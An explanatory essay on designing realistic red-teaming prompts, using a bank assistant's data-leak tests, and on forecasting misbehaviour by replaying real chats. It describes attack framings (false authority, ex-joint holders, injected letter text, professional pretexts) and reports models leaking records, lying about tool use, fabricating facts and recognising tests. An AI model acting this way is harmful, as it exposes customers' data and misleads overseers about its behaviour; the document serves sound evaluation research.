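# Realistic context in red-teaming prompts and the problem of repeated scenarios

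## What a red-teaming prompt contains and what its result can show

Red teaming is testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The term comes from military exercises in which one group, the red team, plays the enemy. In AI, the tester writes an input that might draw out bad behaviour, gives it to the model being tested (the target model) and records what the model does. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the practice in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured search for flaws, often in a controlled environment and with the developers' cooperation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that a red team can adapt its tests to a particular system, whereas a benchmark puts the same questions to every model. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects to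 the common use of the term for any AI testing, because red teaming is only one phase of a longer search for faults.

Once the target has replied, a judge decides whether it misbehaved. The judge can be a person, a short program that searches the reply for a forbidden string, or another language model with a list of criteria. The share of test prompts on which the target misbehaves is called the failure rate, or the attack success rate in papers on attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this rate depends heavily on how many replies the tester samples for each prompt. If a prompt has a 1 per cent chance of producing a bad reply, a tester who samples one reply will rarely record a failure, but a tester who samples 392 and counts the prompt as a failure if any of them is bad will record one about 98 per cent of the time.

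### The parts of a prompt

Suppose a bank runs a customer chat assistant with a tool for looking up accounts, and wants to know whether the assistant will disclose one customer's data to someone else. The simplest test is to ask a single question, "What is the balance on Helen Marsh's account?"

On its own, that question tests very little, because the model has no information about the bank, the account or Helen Marsh. It will probably reply that it cannot see accounts, or it may make up a figure, and neither reply discloses anything. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes had a similar problem when they tested AI agents for data leaks (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). They marked a safety criterion as not applicable whenever the agent never took the step at which a leak could happen, so that they would not count an agent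 as safe merely because it had failed to get that far.

For the question to be a real test, the tester has to supply the situation around it: who asks, why, through which product and with which tools. Supplying this is called contextualisation. In the broad sense, a red-teaming prompt is everything the tester gives the target, and it has six parts.

| Part | Bare request | The same request in context |
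|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Disclosing a customer's data to someone else | The same |
| Requester | Unknown | Daniel Marsh, Helen's son, who has logged in as himself |
| Motive | Unknown | He wants to pay his mother's care home while she is in hospital |
| Product setting | None | Instructions that make the model the bank's assistant and forbid it to discuss an account with anyone but the holder; a look-up tool; an invented record for Helen Marsh |
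| Course of the conversation | One message | Daniel asks about a payment of his own, gets his answer, then brings up his mother |
| Wording | One plain question | Two hurried, polite sentences that end in the same question |

The harm category is the kind of misbehaviour that the prompt tests for, and it must be clearly defined. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study and found that some asked for things a company's rules would not forbid, such as an explanation of how adult websites charge their subscribers. Answering such a question is not a failure. The bank must likewise decide beforehand whether the assistant fails if it merely confirms that Helen Marsh is a customer.

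The requester and the motive are separate parts of a prompt because the same person can ask for good or bad reasons. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team divides a test into the system, actor, tactics, weakness and resulting harm. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), Wang, Knight and colleagues recommend that testers consider the adversary's goal, potential gain and level of access. Even if Daniel is sincere, an assistant that reads him his mother's balance has broken the bank's rule.

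Whether a reply is a failure depends on the product setting. Wang and colleagues give the example of dark or explicit material, which a tool for novelists might allow and a maths tutor for children might not. In a bank, most of the setting is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any customer writes. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test environment with a simulated bank, has a typical rule that the assistant must get two correct details out of date of birth, email, phone number and address before opening customer data. A name alone is not enough. The card agent in *VAmoS Bench* (2026) may open the record to check the caller's answers, but it must read nothing back until they match. The model therefore has access to the data while it talks to someone it has not verified, a situation that a bare question cannot reproduce.

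Earlier messages in a conversation can also change the right answer. In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) built a simulated bank with 17 tools, 698 internal policy documents and callers who try to defraud it, and graded each conversation as a whole. For example, a transfer between a customer's own accounts is routine unless the customer has said earlier that the money belongs to someone else. A tester who sends only the last message would mark the transfer as correct.

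The wording is the easiest part of a prompt to vary and the first part a reader notices. The scenario is the situation that the prompt describes or sets up, apart from its exact wording. Two prompts can differ in nearly every word and still set up the same scenario.

### Three prompts from one template

Suppose the tester is pleased with the Daniel Marsh prompt and asks a language model for more like it. The set now contains these:

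- Daniel Marsh's mother has gone into hospital overnight, and he asks for her balance so that he can pay her care home.
- Aisha Rahman's husband has had a car accident abroad, and she asks which insurer his account pays each month.
- Tom Kowalski's grandfather has lost his wallet at an airport, and Tom asks whether the old man's card still has money on it before the flight closes.

The three prompts differ in the names, the family tie, the place and the item of data, and they share few words, but they give the assistant nearly the same test. In each, a close relative writes in a sudden emergency about a customer who cannot easily speak for themselves, and there is a reason to hurry. A scenario that recurs across many prompts with only the details changed is called a scenario template. An assistant that has learned to respond to family emergencies with sympathy and the bank's helpline number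 will pass all three prompts, and would very likely pass three hundred written from the same template.

A test of the same harm category should include at least four other scenarios, and changing the names or hospitals in the template will not produce any of them.

In one scenario, the requester claims to be a colleague on an internal desk at the bank who needs the record for a routine task. The request involves no illness or pleading. The assistant has to decide how much to trust a claim of authority made through a customer chat. In a test from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an agent took such a claim at face value and handed over a customer's contact details.

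A former joint account holder is a harder case, because this person was entitled to see the account until recently and still knows the other holder's birth date, address and phone number. A two-out-of-four check offers little protection against someone who shared a household with the customer. Pai and Xian distinguish establishing who somebody is from establishing what that person may do.

The debt collector is a stranger with a business reason and a formal manner, and may want only to confirm a small fact, such as that the customer still holds an account, which a one-word answer can disclose. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested twelve open models that were given the invented records of three people and told to disclose each record only to its owner. Every model answered most yes-or-no questions about somebody else's record.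 A filter that looks for account numbers would have let those answers through.

In the last scenario, the user may be an honest customer who uploads a letter and wants help with it, but the letter contains text telling the assistant to fetch another customer's record. That request comes from whoever wrote the letter, and the assistant should treat it as text to read rather than an order to follow. How the assistant behaves towards relatives, or people in general, matters little here.

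### Three claims a result may support

A tester can use a single scenario to show that a failure exists, but needs more than one to claim that it occurs at a certain rate or that one model is safer than another.

Suppose the assistant does read Daniel his mother's balance. If the bank believed that its assistant never discloses data to third parties, this one transcript is enough to refute it, and the tester needs no second scenario. The tester must still check that the figure matches the record, since a model can invent a balance. The failure should also recur when somebody repeats the test, and the instructions and tools should be ones that the real product has. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an existence proof and exempt it from most of their criticism because it doesn't try to measure anything. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*,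 adds that a reproduced failure shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, which no clean result can confirm or rule out. If the assistant turns Daniel away, the bank has learned only how it responded to him, and it may still disclose the balance to the former joint holder.

A frequency depends on the set of cases it is measured over. The bank wants to know how often its assistant will leak data across all the requests that real people will send, but the tester measures how often it does so across the prompts in the test set. The test rate can stand in for the real one only if the prompts resemble those requests, and prompts built from a single template resemble only the emergencies. Kaur goes further and argues that a model has no harm rate of its own, because the number also depends on how the tester elicits the behaviour, how the judge scores it, which adversary the tester has in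 mind and how the prompts were drawn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about who is on the red team and what instructions they get.

The joint test by the two safety institutes shows how much a model's measured rate of safe behavior can depend on the scenarios. Each institute contributed six tasks, such as refunds, staff onboarding and flight booking, with simulated users who were sometimes demanding but were not attackers. In the Singapore institute's runs, one of the three models handled data safely in 60 out of 60 runs on the Singapore tasks. On the Korean tasks, with the same test software and the same judge, it did so in 33 of the 55 runs that finished. The Korean institute, which had built its own software, got 59 out of 60 on the Singapore tasks and 27 out of 51 on the Korean tasks for the same model, so the difference seems to come mainly from the tasks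 rather than the software. If Baek and colleagues had used only the Singapore tasks, they would have reported that this model almost never leaks data.

Comparing two models has this difficulty and others. The comparison must use the same scenarios and counting rule for both models, and the judge must make the same kinds of mistakes on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems each fail half the time and the judge correctly judges 80 per cent of the replies from each. The measured failure rates are still 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge raises more false alarms on one system and misses more failures on the other. Kaur notes that telling two models apart also takes more prompts than setting an upper bound on one model's failure rate.

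Even with a perfect judge and plenty of prompts, a test built on a single scenario could rank models in the wrong order, because models have different weaknesses. In FraudBench, Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped eight of nine attempts to take over an account, while Nemotron-3 Ultra stopped three. Against callers who used false authority, urgency or sympathy, Nemotron stopped eight of nine and Gemini stopped six. Pai and Xian decline to rank the models, and the second gap could well be chance because the counts are small and each task ran only once.

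Otroshi Shahreza's figures are firmer, and in them the models' ranking reverses with the form of the request, although the confidentiality rule stays the same and the records come from the same pool of invented people. When a user asked directly for another person's details, Apertus 70B disclosed them in 4 per cent of cases and EuroLLM 22B in 8 per cent. When the user asked indirectly, the rates were 95 per cent for Apertus and 62 per cent for EuroLLM. A hospital that tested only the direct request would have chosen Apertus as the safer model.

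## Writing deployment context into test prompts

Before testers can check a chatbot for a harm such as "disclosing a customer's data to someone else," someone has to turn it into a specific situation. For a bank's chatbot, that means deciding which rule the assistant would break, who might get it to break that rule, and what that person would be using the chat for. A person or a language model then writes the messages and the supporting records. Someone also needs to check that the situation is believable and that the prompt still tests for the harm, because added context can easily spoil the test.

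### The rule and the attacker

A tester first has to know what would count as a failure. Wang and colleagues argue that this should come from the product's safety specification, the rules for what the application may and may not do. They think too much published red teaming tests models against abstract social biases or ethical principles instead. Without a product, a test has no settled right answer, as their example of the novelists' tool and the maths tutor showed. They cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested a model by itself and ignored where people would use it. A specification turns a vague worry like "financial misuse" into an event that a tester can try to bring about and a judge can recognise. The judge can also score failures by severity. For example, an assistant that confirms that a customer has an account breaks the bank's rule less badly than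 one that reads out the balance.

An outside tester may have no specification. Wang and colleagues advise such a tester to infer a plausible one from common industry practice or the developer's stated goals, and to use it even if it remains hypothetical. This is better than having no rule, but the test results then depend on the guess. For example, if the real bank lets someone with power of attorney see the account but the tester's inferred specification forbids it, the tester will record a leak each time the assistant correctly helps such a person.

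The tester also needs a threat model, a term from computer security for a description of the attacker, including what they know and can do. Besides the attacker's goal, gain and level of access, Wang and colleagues say it should cover whether the attacker is the user or an outside party whose text reaches the model, how many attackers there are, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they are talking to, and whether they can keep trying. These details rule out some popular tests. For example, an attacker who openly sends a bank's assistant ten thousand variations of one question is unrealistic, because the bank can block the user or fix the weakness long before the last one.

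For an office product, Wang and colleagues want some red teamers to behave like ordinary staff and others like intruders who have logged in to the workspace. The organiser should build a simulated version of the product for both groups. If the simulation is much simpler than the real environment, the tester should estimate the difference and report it.

This argument about research priorities leaves two problems for whoever writes the prompts. The first is that a threat model describes a kind of attacker but not how common that kind is. The bank's tester may have good descriptions of a former spouse and a debt collector and still not know whether to write one prompt about each, or ten about the spouse for every one about the collector. A bank whose assistant is already in use could consult its chat logs. The second problem is that a test derived from rules can only detect breaches of rules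 that somebody thought to write. If the specification doesn't cover whether the assistant should be as patient with customers who write poor English as with everybody else, no prompt derived from it will test for that. One of the abstract bias tests that Wang and colleagues would give lower priority might have detected the difference in treatment.

### Lists of uses and users

A tester who knows the rule and the likely attackers can list what people do with the product and who uses it. Customers use the bank's assistant to trace a payment, replace a card, change an address, order a statement or dispute a charge. Its users include account holders, joint holders, former joint holders, relatives, executors and debt collectors. Five uses and six kinds of user make thirty combinations. The tester removes the ones that make no sense, such as a debt collector who wants a new card, and decides how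 many prompts to write for each of the rest.

In *AART*, Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023) at Google Research made an early attempt to automate this, testing it on an imaginary writing application with users all over the world. A language model first produced three lists: activities that the product's policy would forbid help with, such as credit card fraud; kinds of text that people might request, such as a Wikipedia article or a comedy routine; and regions. Developers are then supposed to prune the lists and set the mix. Next, the model received a forbidden activity with a randomly drawn kind of text and region, and wrote a request that combined them. It also had to explain how the request matched each of the three, so every prompt came with labels. Finally, developers count the labels to see what the set covers.

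Radharapu and colleagues skipped the pruning for their demonstration, and mentions were concentrated in a few regions and activities. Five regions (Mexico, Europe, Africa, Asia and Micronesia) made up 53.4 per cent of all mentions of a region. Five activities, including cockfighting, made up 31.6 per cent of all mentions of an activity. The count found no poems, legal documents or memos, although it relied on keywords and may have missed some. Radharapu and colleagues concede that this may not be the balance a developer would want. Micronesia, for example, is unlikely to belong among the top five regions for a global product. A list of regions doesn't include their populations, so someone has to add them.

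These prompts also give little context. One combines insurance fraud, a YouTube video and Chicago, but includes no records, no tools and no product with its own rules. Changing Chicago to Toronto would not change the decision the model has to make. Later pipelines also assemble prompts from labelled ingredients, but those ingredients describe more of the situation.

### One bank prompt, field by field

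Take a former joint holder with a question about a payment. The tester might choose these values:

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The assistant discusses an account only with a current holder, who must first give two correct personal details | Product specification |
| Requester | Colin Tranter, whose name came off his joint account with Ruth Tranter in March | List of users |
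| Knowledge and access | Ruth's date of birth and phone number; the public chat, with a few attempts at most | Threat model |
| Motive | The couple sold a car, and he suspects that Ruth has the money | Threat model |
| Item he wants | Whether the dealer's payment has arrived | List of uses |
| Product setting | The bank's instructions, a look-up tool, and a record that shows Ruth as sole holder and a payment from the dealer | Specification and simulation |
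| Course of the conversation | He asks how long transfers between banks take, then asks about the payment | Tester's choice |

The tester gives these fields to a language model and asks for Colin's messages and the account record. Suppose that in the first draft Colin refers to "our account" and the model, to keep the story consistent, lists him in the record as a joint holder. Colin is now entitled to the answer, though a reviewer would still call the exchange realistic. An assistant that answers him has behaved correctly, but a judge told to look for disclosure to a former holder will count a failure.

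The tester corrects the record and asks for another version, in which Colin mentions that he is no longer on the account and knows he probably shouldn't be asking. Giving him the information would now be harmful again, but the prompt is too easy, and a man who wanted the information would be unlikely to mention the one fact that disqualifies him. In the third version, he writes as though nothing had changed and supplies Ruth's date of birth and phone number when the assistant asks for them. The assistant can now answer correctly only if it checks who currently holds the account.

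The two checks conflict, because the details that make a request more believable often make it more legitimate too. So the tester has to check for the harm again after every rewrite. As a control, the tester can rerun Colin's messages with a record that still lists him as a joint holder, and the assistant should then answer him. If it refuses him both times, it is refusing everyone who asks about a payment, and its good result on the first run is little evidence of how well it protects data.

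Test designers also choose the length of the conversation, which affects the result. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with a simulated user who could press an AI agent, first with a limit of four turns and then with a limit of ten. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3 to 49.4 per cent. Most of the increase came from scenarios in which small errors build up over many steps, where the share rose from 62.9 to 80 per cent.

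### Professions, incidents and taxonomies

One tester can fill in such a table a few dozen times, but a set of thousands of prompts needs another source of values. Three recent pipelines have each tried a different one.

In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) give a model with weak safety training short descriptions of invented characters, one at a time. Language models had derived these descriptions from web text. The model writes a harmful request from each character's point of view, often as a technical question that an engineer or a pharmacist might ask at work. For a first batch, six small target models answered every prompt and a judge model marked the replies. A prompt earned one point for each target that replied unsafely. Diao and colleagues then trained another model, the verifier, to predict this score from the prompt alone, so they did not have to collect six replies for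 each of the many later prompts. One set contains the 820 prompts with six points, and another contains the 6,342 with five.

Prompts with low scores go back to the first model for rewriting. One round on 50,000 prompts with no points produced 135 with six points and 483 with five, together only a little over 1 per cent.

GPT-4o replied unsafely to 82 per cent of the prompts in the smaller set, compared with about 3 per cent at most on four sets written by people. When Diao and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to judge whether the prompts were harmful, it flagged 70 per cent of them, so the professional setting seems to hide the harm mainly when the model is answering. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about today's systems. A more lasting problem is that the verifier rewards success, so a prompt that defeats all six targets gets the top score even if no pharmacist would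 ever send it. Diao and colleagues use selected examples to argue that their prompts are realistic.

The filter also determines which characters appear in the set. Among the characters behind the most successful prompts, 21 per cent work in healthcare and wellness, 19 per cent in construction and 14 per cent in manufacturing. Half are advanced practitioners, while beginners account for only 57 prompts. A hospital supplier might find this mix useful, but it would not represent a bank's customers well.

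Prompts based on reported incidents seem more likely to be realistic, since the harm has already happened to somebody. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) draws on the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, and on existing red-teaming sets. A language model proposes a topic, the software retrieves matching incidents, and the model writes a prompt that could lead to a harm of that kind. Fixed rules then test whether the prompt falls within the subject, a second check tests whether the source supports the label "harmful", and a judge model scores the prompt's quality. Three small models respond to the prompts that pass all three checks, so that the next round can concentrate on prompts the models don't all handle the same way. Eight rounds left 4,656 candidates, from which Deniz and colleagues selected 1,768, chiefly for how much a larger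 panel of models disagreed on them.

Only 830 of those 1,768 prompts come from incidents. The pipeline made the other 938 by altering the surface of a prompt while keeping its harmful aim. A prompt based on a real incident can still be unrealistic. In one that Deniz and colleagues print, the user announces that he controls the whole system before asking how to make a teammate take the blame for a mistake, which is not how people in offices write. For the human check, two annotators labelled 200 randomly chosen prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline and agreed on 93.5 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the prompts are harmful, but the check did not assess whether anyone would send them.

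Deniz and colleagues tested privacy with templates instead of incidents. They inserted invented personal details into legal and medical texts and used the texts in six kinds of task. The 24 models they tested revealed the details in 14.9 per cent of cases when the request looked like a database query and in 93.9 per cent when it asked for a paraphrase. The kind of task clearly matters a great deal, as it did when Otroshi Shahreza compared direct with indirect requests. But the higher figure is hard to interpret without a product specification, because a paraphrase that keeps a patient's name leaks nothing if the user is the patient's own doctor.

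Jia and colleagues start from the ways an AI agent can go wrong, which they divide into five broad types and sixteen subtypes, such as carrying on after a stop signal or treating silence as approval. Each subtype has a written brief that covers how the failure comes about, the limits of the agent's authority, the tools, the kind of pressure the simulated user applies, a safe and a risky course of action, and the criteria for the judge. Human experts write seven complete scenarios for each subtype. GPT-5.4 then expands these into a hundred more, a second model scores them, and a selection step keeps sixty while limiting how many share a domain, theme or type of tool use. With the experts' seven, that makes 67 scenarios per subtype and 1,072 in all, of which GPT-5.4 wrote 960.

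This comes closest to the table for Colin Tranter. An AutoRed prompt gives the target a message with a professional background, whereas a scenario from Jia and colleagues also gives it a job, records, working tools and a user who pushes back. The brief includes a safe course of action, so the target can pass without refusing to act. The drawback is that the set can contain only failures that fit one of the sixteen subtypes.

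Diao and colleagues keep prompts that succeed, Deniz and colleagues favour prompts that separate one model from another, and Jia and colleagues keep prompts that score well and fill out their taxonomy. None of these filters selects prompts by how often the situation would occur in use. A failure rate on any of these sets is therefore the rate among prompts that passed its filter.

### Checking prompts one at a time

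To check realism, Jia and colleagues had two annotators, students with a background in AI, each rate the same 160 of the 960 model-written scenarios, ten from every subtype. The annotators rated on five-point scales whether the scenario matched its subtype, whether the role, task, pressure and consequences were plausible, and whether the tools suited the task. A judgment passed if all three ratings were at least 3 ("acceptable"). Of the 320 judgments, 307 (95.9 per cent) passed, and the average realism rating was 4.31. The annotators reached the same verdict on 147 of the 160 scenarios.

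There are two reasons to discount the figure a little. Jia and colleagues took the ten scenarios in the order the filter left them, so if the filter put the best ones first, the sample makes the rest look better than they are. Each annotator also spent only two hours on the job, or 45 seconds per scenario, even though every scenario has its own roles, records and tools. A random sample would fix the first problem, and giving annotators more time would fix the second.

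Neither would reveal repetition, because each rating concerns a single scenario and repetition can only be detected by comparing scenarios. If GPT-5.4 had written one excellent scenario and 959 copies of it with new job titles, the annotators would have found all 160 scenarios in their sample plausible, and the pass rate would have been 100 per cent.

The scenarios Jia and colleagues print suggest that this is a practical worry. In one, a user presses a legal assistant to publish a contract before counsel has confirmed it, because a partner is waiting. In another, a user wants a release coordinator to approve a software update before the manager has replied, because the release window is closing. In a third, a healthcare assistant has to decide where to send a patient without the clinician, because the queue is backing up. In the fourth, a permit assistant faces an approaching occupancy deadline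 while a fire-safety reinspection is outstanding. The scenarios are believable, come from different industries and cover three subtypes, but in each one an approval is pending, time is short, and the user wants the agent to act now and sort out the rest later. An agent with a fixed habit of asking for confirmation would therefore do well on all four.

A handful of printed examples cannot show how common the pattern is among the 1,072, but the briefs also suggest that it is common. Jia and colleagues print five of the sixteen briefs, and all five call for urgency or pressure to finish the task, so a generator that kept producing deadlines was following its instructions. The limits on domain, theme and tool use would not necessarily help, since the contract and the triage queue already differ in those respects.

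The same thing would happen at the bank. Daniel Marsh, Aisha Rahman and Tom Kowalski each have a believable reason to write, and none of them is entitled to an answer. A reviewer who read their prompts on three different days would approve all three.

The prompts need to be compared with one another, but a large set has too many pairs for people to check. The 960 scenarios form 460,320 pairs, and at 45 seconds each, comparing them would take one annotator more than 5,700 hours. Some pipelines therefore use software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists. Deniz and colleagues use such distances to remove near-copies and to spread out their final selection. Diao and colleagues report an average diversity score of 0.83 for their smaller set, against 0.29 to 0.67 for five other methods. These figures describe the set as a whole, but they reflect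 topic and wording as well as the situation. A prompt about a contract and one about a hospital queue can be far apart on such a measure even when the agent faces the same decision in both.

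## Replaying real conversations with a new model

A bank that already runs an assistant has a record of what customers ask it and how often. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method, called deployment simulation, for turning such records into a test. Testers take conversations with an earlier model and let the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this on ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Testers don't have to invent a requester or a motive, and a situation that makes up 2 per cent of the logged use will make up about 2 per cent of the test.

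### From chat log to forecast

Suppose the bank wants to move its assistant to a newer model. It draws customer messages at random from recent chats. One might be Colin Tranter's question about the car dealer's payment. For each message, the bank keeps the conversation up to and including that message, with the old model's earlier replies, and deletes the rest. The new model then writes the next reply, using the same instructions and tools as the real assistant as far as the bank can reproduce them.

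An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the bank's list, and the bank adds any the audit finds. For each kind, the bank gives a judge model fixed instructions and counts the replies the judge marks. If the judge marks 12 replies in 100,000 as leaks, the forecast is 12 leaks per 100,000 replies after launch. Once the new model is in service, the bank runs the same judges on real chats and compares each resulting rate with its forecast. Williams and colleagues treat this check, which reveals bad forecasts, as part of the method.

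The replay stops after one reply because the real Colin is not there to answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from two weeks of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Each model after the first can answer its predecessor's users, which allows three forecasts. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine cover dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's output, and open remarks by the model that it is being tested. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge throughout.

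The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the software and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main analysis uses the second set, which came too late to inform the launch. The first set did not significantly beat either of the team's simpler comparison methods.

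### How close the forecasts came

One of those simpler methods assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that the company kept because they had made earlier models misbehave. These exist for only nine of the 20 categories.

Replay and the difficult prompts differ most in how well they predict whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content. Its real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6, but every model had zero failures on the difficult prompts, so they predicted no change each time. Although this is a real weakness of a fixed set of prompts, replay's lead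 is much smaller without extremism, at 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate barely moved, replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

Replay also forecasts the rate itself. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

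The correlation makes the method look better than it is. GPT-5.4's rates run from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing that made-up facts are more common than extremism, which is already clear from GPT-5.2's rates. The correlation calculated from the figures that Williams and colleagues print for GPT-5.4 is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

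Their own statistical test gave a similar result. Replay came closer to the actual rate than the no-change assumption did in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4 behaving much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, and to a fixed bias in their software that hurt replay's forecasts most where little changed. This is plausible, but developers learn which categories changed only after the release, so they cannot know beforehand which forecasts to prefer. Replay also gave a better estimate than the difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not present this as a confirmed result, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

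Some individual forecasts show how much the quality varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

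Lying about tools more than tripled, and replay predicted this almost exactly. Calculator hacking also tripled, but replay's estimate was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and acts as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can currently rely on the method.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit step. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the team later replayed that model's launch. A tester working from a product's rules would be unlikely to write a prompt for it. However, this is a single case, involving a fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. That result rules out only new misbehaviour more frequent than about 3 in 100,000, and only if the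 audit always catches anything that occurs ten times in the sample.

### Different prompts or a different environment

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the messages were the same, so any gap between this replay and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the difference in conditions, apart from chance. Different messages must explain any gap between this replay and the original forecast.

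In a hypothetical example, the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000, the replay of the new model's own conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 30. The change in messages accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 2.5, which multiply to the threefold error. The two errors can also go in opposite directions and partly cancel, so a forecast may be close to the real rate despite containing both.

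In the study, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that sampled the model's replies differently from the live product. They have since fixed that software.

Tool results are harder to reproduce because they change over time. Suppose Colin wrote to the bank in February, when he was still a joint account holder, and the bank replays the chat in April. The look-up tool now shows Ruth as the only holder. A reply that was correct in February counts as a leak in the replay, which makes the bank's forecast too high. To avoid this, the bank has to restore the record as it stood on the day of the chat.

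Restoring everything is often impossible for software agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one job, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools in a test on about 120,000 jobs that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The realism win rate, which is how often a judge shown a real and a simulated transcript mistakes the simulated one for the real one, was 11.6 per cent at first. It rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, when the imitator could consult the original job, the code as it stood at the time, a store of past tool results and read-only network services. An outside tester would not have most of these materials. The judge was also GPT-5.4, and a different judge might notice things that it missed.

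The finding that messages matter less than the environment may not hold for other launches, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive models in the same product, only months apart. Even so, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that. Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

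### Whether the model recognises a replay

Models can often tell when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they would in normal use. Real conversations should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented ones.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real conversations or tests. It labelled 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.12 per cent of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 per cent of conventional tests across six groups. They also looked for reasoning about oversight in the chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer. This appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, 0.076 per cent of replays and 0.84 to 76 per cent of conventional tests, depending on the group.

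The match between replay and real use is convincing, but GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. A new model that has to continue a chat containing an older model's replies might notice something odd. The contrast with conventional tests is less informative than the percentages make it seem. Those tests included competition mathematics and set programming exercises, and GPT-5.2 recognised them mostly by obvious signs such as exam-style questions. None resembled Colin's carefully written request, so the comparison doesn't show how well a good contextualised prompt would do.

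### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has the logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could make these forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They replayed 100,000 of its conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for dishonest and evasive conduct from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

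This is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but the average obscures a large weakness. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar analysis on five models and found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools. About two-thirds of their sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of only a greeting.

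Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 check for any misconduct in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts by 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about how models act when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score largely reflects everyday faults. Such a ranking might help a bank choose a supplier, but the bank would still not know how often the chosen model leaks data.

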